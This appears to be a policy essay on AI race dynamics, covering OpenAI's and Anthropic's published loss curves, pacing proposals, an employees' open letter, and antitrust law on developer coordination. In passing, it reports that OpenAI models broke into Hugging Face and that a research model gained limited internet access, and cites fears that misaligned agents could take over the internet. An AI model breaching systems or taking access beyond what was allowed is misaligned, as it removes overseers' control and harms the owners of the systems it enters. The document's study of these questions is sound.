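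Companies could also manipulate their perplexity scores, especially if low scores brought restrictions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly on ordinary text wherever a Z appeared, and so look weaker than it was. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless a company sabotages its model on the test text.

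### Anthropic replies with its own curve

OpenAI's disclosure soon led to another. Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so. Mowshowitz also quoted the campaigner Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside knowledge, that the private version of METR's report already contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Claude's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and says he is "responding in kind". Like Pachocki, he wants developers to work together on measures that could help them control the pace of AI. He warns that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the data and units differ (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic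 Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic hasn't released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Competitors therefore learned that beating Anthropic's public models wouldn't be enough to overtake the company.

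At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company uses, according to 机器之心. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Some of these models were at the frontier when they came out. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations as a threshold for deciding which developers it covers, so a company might one day build a very capable model without passing it.

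Twelve days after OpenAI published its curve, Anthropic published its own and described it as a direct response. This is some of the clearest evidence that one developer's openness can encourage another's, because no law required either company to publish. It doesn't show that the exchange made the race safer. Each company now knows more about the other's progress, and in the model this would lead hostile teams that are almost level to take more risks. If the exchange also helped them agree on restraint, that could outweigh the danger, but the model can't be used to predict whether it will.

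### Which disclosures help a rival most

A disclosure can be very useful to a rival without making the race more dangerous, and the reverse is also possible. The table ranks four kinds of information by how much they would probably help a competitor build or sell better models, from least to most. The last column gives the likely effect on the race model.

| What a developer publishes | How it helps a rival | Likely effect on the race |
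|---|---|---|
| Plans and safety rules | Shows when the developer might slow down | Could reduce hostility, if rivals believe the promises |
| Capability levels | Show what is possible and which kinds of research are paying off | Could calm or speed up the race, depending on the gap |
| Safety methods | Save the cost of inventing safeguards, and may allow an earlier release | Make safety cost less speed |
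| Training methods | Help to build a more capable model directly | Shrink the leader's advantage |

Plans come first because they contain almost nothing a rival could use to train a model. They could still improve safety a good deal. If a believable plan lowered hostility from 1 to 0.5, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. But a careless company can copy a careful company's promises, so rivals have good reason to doubt such promises. A less careful competitor might also learn from a plan to pause when it would have a chance to get ahead.

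A safety method can help a rival more than a capability score would, because the rival can use it. But a small change to the race model shows why publishing the method may still be worthwhile. Suppose both teams adopt a method that halves how much each unit of safety slows them down. To make up for a lead of 0.2, the rival would have to give up 0.4 of its safety instead of 0.2. In a fully hostile race, the leader could then maintain safety of 0.4, twice as much as before. This gain in safety would disappear if the method helped the rival so much that the lead fell by half or more.

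Competitors benefit most from learning about training methods, and details about data may be especially valuable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of publicly known methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, while improvements to the models themselves reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest experiments used only about 10^19 operations, far fewer than frontier training runs, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. If the pattern holds there, a developer could give away more by describing how it chose and cleaned its training data than by describing its model's design.

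In the race model, if publishing a training method cut the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1, it would halve the safety the leader could maintain in a fully hostile race without falling behind. Some companies still publish their methods. Microsoft AI (2026) described how it designed and trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, saying it hoped to encourage a "transparent and science-driven approach" to AI. The company presents the model as competitive with others of a similar size, so it may have had less of a lead to protect than Anthropic or OpenAI.

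Capability levels are the hardest to classify, because a single number can reveal something about methods. Competitors could learn from OpenAI's perplexity record that pretraining still improves models, but not how to do it better. McCandlish's figure reveals more. A rival that had blamed its weaker models on having too few chips now has reason to think Anthropic is ahead because of better methods or data, and to look for those instead.

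## Can developers coordinate through public plans without harming competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had published their models' prediction scores partly to help developers agree on how fast AI should advance. Such an agreement might make AI development safer. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, because such agreements usually hurt customers.

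### How a public statement can coordinate rivals

Suppose two developers would each like to slow down, but only if the other does too. Each gets 4 points if both slow down, 2 if both race, 3 if it races while the other slows down, and 0 if it slows down alone. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* points from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. It does better by slowing down if

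4*p* > 2 + *p*, so *p* > 2/3.

If each company thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival will slow down, both will race, although both would prefer a slower pace. If each then announces that it is willing to slow down, and the announcements raise both estimates to three quarters, both will slow down without a signed agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an announcement alone doesn't give either company a reason to slow down.

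The economist Robert Aumann pointed out a weakness in this kind of reassurance in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A company that has secretly decided to race gets 3 points instead of 2 if its rival slows down, so it has as much reason to promise restraint as a company that means it. The rival therefore has a reason to ignore the promise. The rival would learn more from something it could check, such as a costly delay or a report from inspectors inside the company.

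### The employees' letter

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers launched an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

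The signatories included some of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown. Dario Amodei signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to do so voluntarily, before the government got involved.

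The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for coordination and weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Their short statement doesn't specify the tools, who would decide to use them, or what would justify a slowdown, and it doesn't commit any employer to anything. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that AI might soon need to slow down but that no developer could risk slowing down alone.

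### Amodei's September essay and the replies

OpenAI's leaders were discussing a slowdown before Amodei proposed one in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Sam Altman had raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

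The next day, Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

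Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to verify the companies' promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and has since let METR staff into the company. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

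*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that evening. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales in a slowdown, had dissented two days earlier. Each company could see from the replies that its rivals might cooperate, but agreeing with an essay didn't require any of them to act. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it was to get everyone to agree.

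### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its own work twice. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

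OpenAI's eleven-day pause was a fairly small sacrifice. If the company had been three months ahead of its closest rival, the pause would have used up about an eighth of its lead. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui reports that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep serving existing ones. If OpenAI could use some of the idle training chips for customers, the sacrifice was smaller.

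OpenAI paused both times after failures in its own systems, and resumed without waiting for its rivals to act. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but weaker evidence that it would keep to a shared limit when its own models seemed to be behaving well.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on his call for a slower pace. Among other measures, he suggested that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

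Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic calls this experimental. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives a rough idea of how much longer the company would accept waiting if the law also bound its competitors.

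Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. He considered it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The length of the delay makes it a more convincing signal than a promise, at least if the company would otherwise have been ready to start, which only someone with inside access could confirm.

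The same day, Altman and Brockman set out a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes their two principles: developers should agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Where the first limit was set would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure.

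They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit can restrain a company even if better safeguards would let it go further. But a company that sets its own limit and judges its own safeguards can usually find a reason to continue.

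Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that if companies limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan discussed outside evaluators, whom OpenAI's essays had left out. The two competitors had agreed that limits might be useful and were now arguing in public about how to measure them.

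### When does a public plan become an illegal agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't violate Section 1, but competitors can make an illegal agreement without writing anything down. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

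Similar behaviour alone isn't enough to show an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that competing in another company's area might make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

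AI developers could argue that they too had separate reasons to slow down, such as the Hugging Face breach. But their public arguments for coordination make that defence harder. When companies do something that would be against their interests unless their competitors did it too, courts treat that as evidence of an agreement. Developers describe slowing down in just this way when they say that it would hurt any company that did it alone.

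A private exchange usually looks worse than a public statement, because competitors can settle details without customers knowing. Public statements also have legitimate audiences, including investors and lawmakers. But openness isn't a complete defence. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. Valassis settled the case, which the commission brought under a separate law that can cover such an invitation even if nobody accepts it.

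Companies can't excuse an agreement simply by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, saying that judges must ask how an agreement affects competition, and that only Congress can decide that competition is against the public interest.

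In 1969, the Justice Department also accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy. They had allegedly delayed making their products safer, whereas AI developers want to delay more capable systems so that safety can catch up. That difference might help the developers persuade a judge, but customers could still lose access to better products.

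Competitors have much more freedom when they ask the government to act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court protected a joint campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt truckers. The table applies these principles to what AI developers might do. It can list only the likely legal treatment because no court has ruled on an agreement to pace AI development.

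| Conduct | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One developer delays its own model | Lawful under Section 1, because there is no agreement |
| Several developers ask Congress to limit the pace of AI | Generally protected, even if the law would hurt their rivals |
| Developers share information about dangerous flaws | Often lawful, if they don't use it to coordinate prices or releases |
| A chief executive publicly offers to slow down if rivals do | Not an agreement by itself, but possibly evidence of one or an unlawful invitation |
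| Developers agree to delay models or cap capabilities | Risky without legislation, even for the sake of safety |

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the dispute over a waiver

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026), the subscribers considered the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement, but they have yet to prove it. Under *Twombly*, they need facts suggesting that the companies reached an understanding. They must also show that the understanding harmed them as customers.

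On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). So the companies were already talking privately when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. Talks about safety don't prove an agreement to slow down, but the subscribers' lawyers could investigate them as well as the day of friendly public replies.

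The companies disagreed about whether they needed legal protection. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Lehane said OpenAI didn't need one and compared the talks to airlines cooperating on safety. Both positions make sense if the companies had different activities in mind. Airlines can share information about a faulty part without agreeing to fly less, but an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would restrict what developers sell.

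A bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Claims Journal reported that lawmakers had added it to an annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of 2026. As described, the bill's antitrust exemption covers sharing information, so two developers that agreed to delay their models would still be at legal risk.

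Critics of big companies distrust even a limited waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

With guidance, companies could learn which forms of cooperation officials are unlikely to challenge, and the law would still apply to everything else. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But the department's answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses. So guidance might have encouraged the companies to hold safety talks, but it might not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

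### Would the leaders' rules burden smaller rivals?

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but called the leading companies' plan "a cartel by any other name". He objected to a few Silicon Valley companies writing the world's safety rules while deciding how fast the technology advances.

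Gomez compared the plan to the American system for rating bonds. In 1975, regulators gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The agencies took money from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis. He also cited European carmakers, which obtained an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced cars because the vehicles were complex and safety-critical.

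Both examples show how a safety or quality argument can protect established companies. The first also points to a risk with Amodei's evaluators, since a small group of approved inspectors could become hard to replace and too close to the companies they inspect. Gomez has a business interest here, because Cohere competes with the leading developers for business customers, but the problem he describes is real and the history is still relevant.

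David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices that license American drivers), and later called the November proposals "regulatory capture". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation would ruin the industry, but a weaker one to the question of who would benefit, since an industry can thrive while its rules keep newcomers out.

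The best evidence against the accusation is that the proposed rules fall mainly on the companies proposing them. Revenue thresholds in California and New York already exempt smaller developers from most duties. In June, Anthropic proposed a federal framework for developers of models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require these developers to publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator, which is more than the two states require. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that they would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent them from choosing the most lenient one.

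An exemption based on revenue matters because many compliance costs don't shrink with the company, so without one, small companies would spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance. Suppose a risk report and an outside evaluation cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 10% for one that earns $50 million.

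Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the revenue threshold spares them, and it recommends looking at companies' experience as well as the text of the bills. An exempt company might still have to produce the same documents if large customers came to expect them. Anthropic's framework would begin with thresholds for computing power but eventually replace them with thresholds for capability, because the company expects dangerous models to need less computing power in future. That would be sensible for safety, but it could bring in a small developer with an efficient model.

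The form of a pacing rule also affects who gains from it. Suppose one company's models score 100 on a test and its rival's score 90. If the rule lets each company improve by only 10 points a year, the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. If the rule instead keeps each company at or below 105 until it has better safeguards, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. OpenAI's proposal for common limits is closer to the second rule, so it may protect the leader less than the first would. But a company could gain an advantage again if it passed the limit by meeting a standard it had helped to write.

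Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Anthropic's delays since then are some evidence that it was sincere, but they don't answer Karpf's objection, because even a sincere company shouldn't necessarily have power over its competitors.

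Safety campaigners have made almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants rules too weak to restrain it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that campaigners complained after the company's draft federal bill leaked in October, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill that would have overridden state laws. Both criticisms can be true, since a law could impose paperwork that small companies struggle to afford and still leave large ones free to take serious risks.

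Amodei's November essay hasn't settled these questions. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In September, Trump had already called fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence "a hoax". However, Amodei notes that a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed.

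### The planned standards body

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight instead of waiting for Congress. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

Companies can lawfully write technical standards together, but the legality depends partly on the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. The Court recognized that private standards can help customers if the procedures stop members with a financial interest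 from controlling the outcome.

The new body would be easier to defend if it gave smaller developers, customers and independent scientists real votes and published the evidence for its standards. Specifying how to test a model would also be safer than deciding when a company may release one. A 2004 federal law limits the antitrust damages that some standards organizations must pay, but only if their procedures are open and balanced, and the limit doesn't cover the participating companies.

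Without the government's involvement, the three companies can move faster, but they can't force anyone else to follow the standards. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek could ignore them and continue at full speed. If the three companies responded by refusing to do business with companies that stayed out, or by persuading customers to boycott them, they would strengthen the standards but also make it easier to argue that they were running a cartel.
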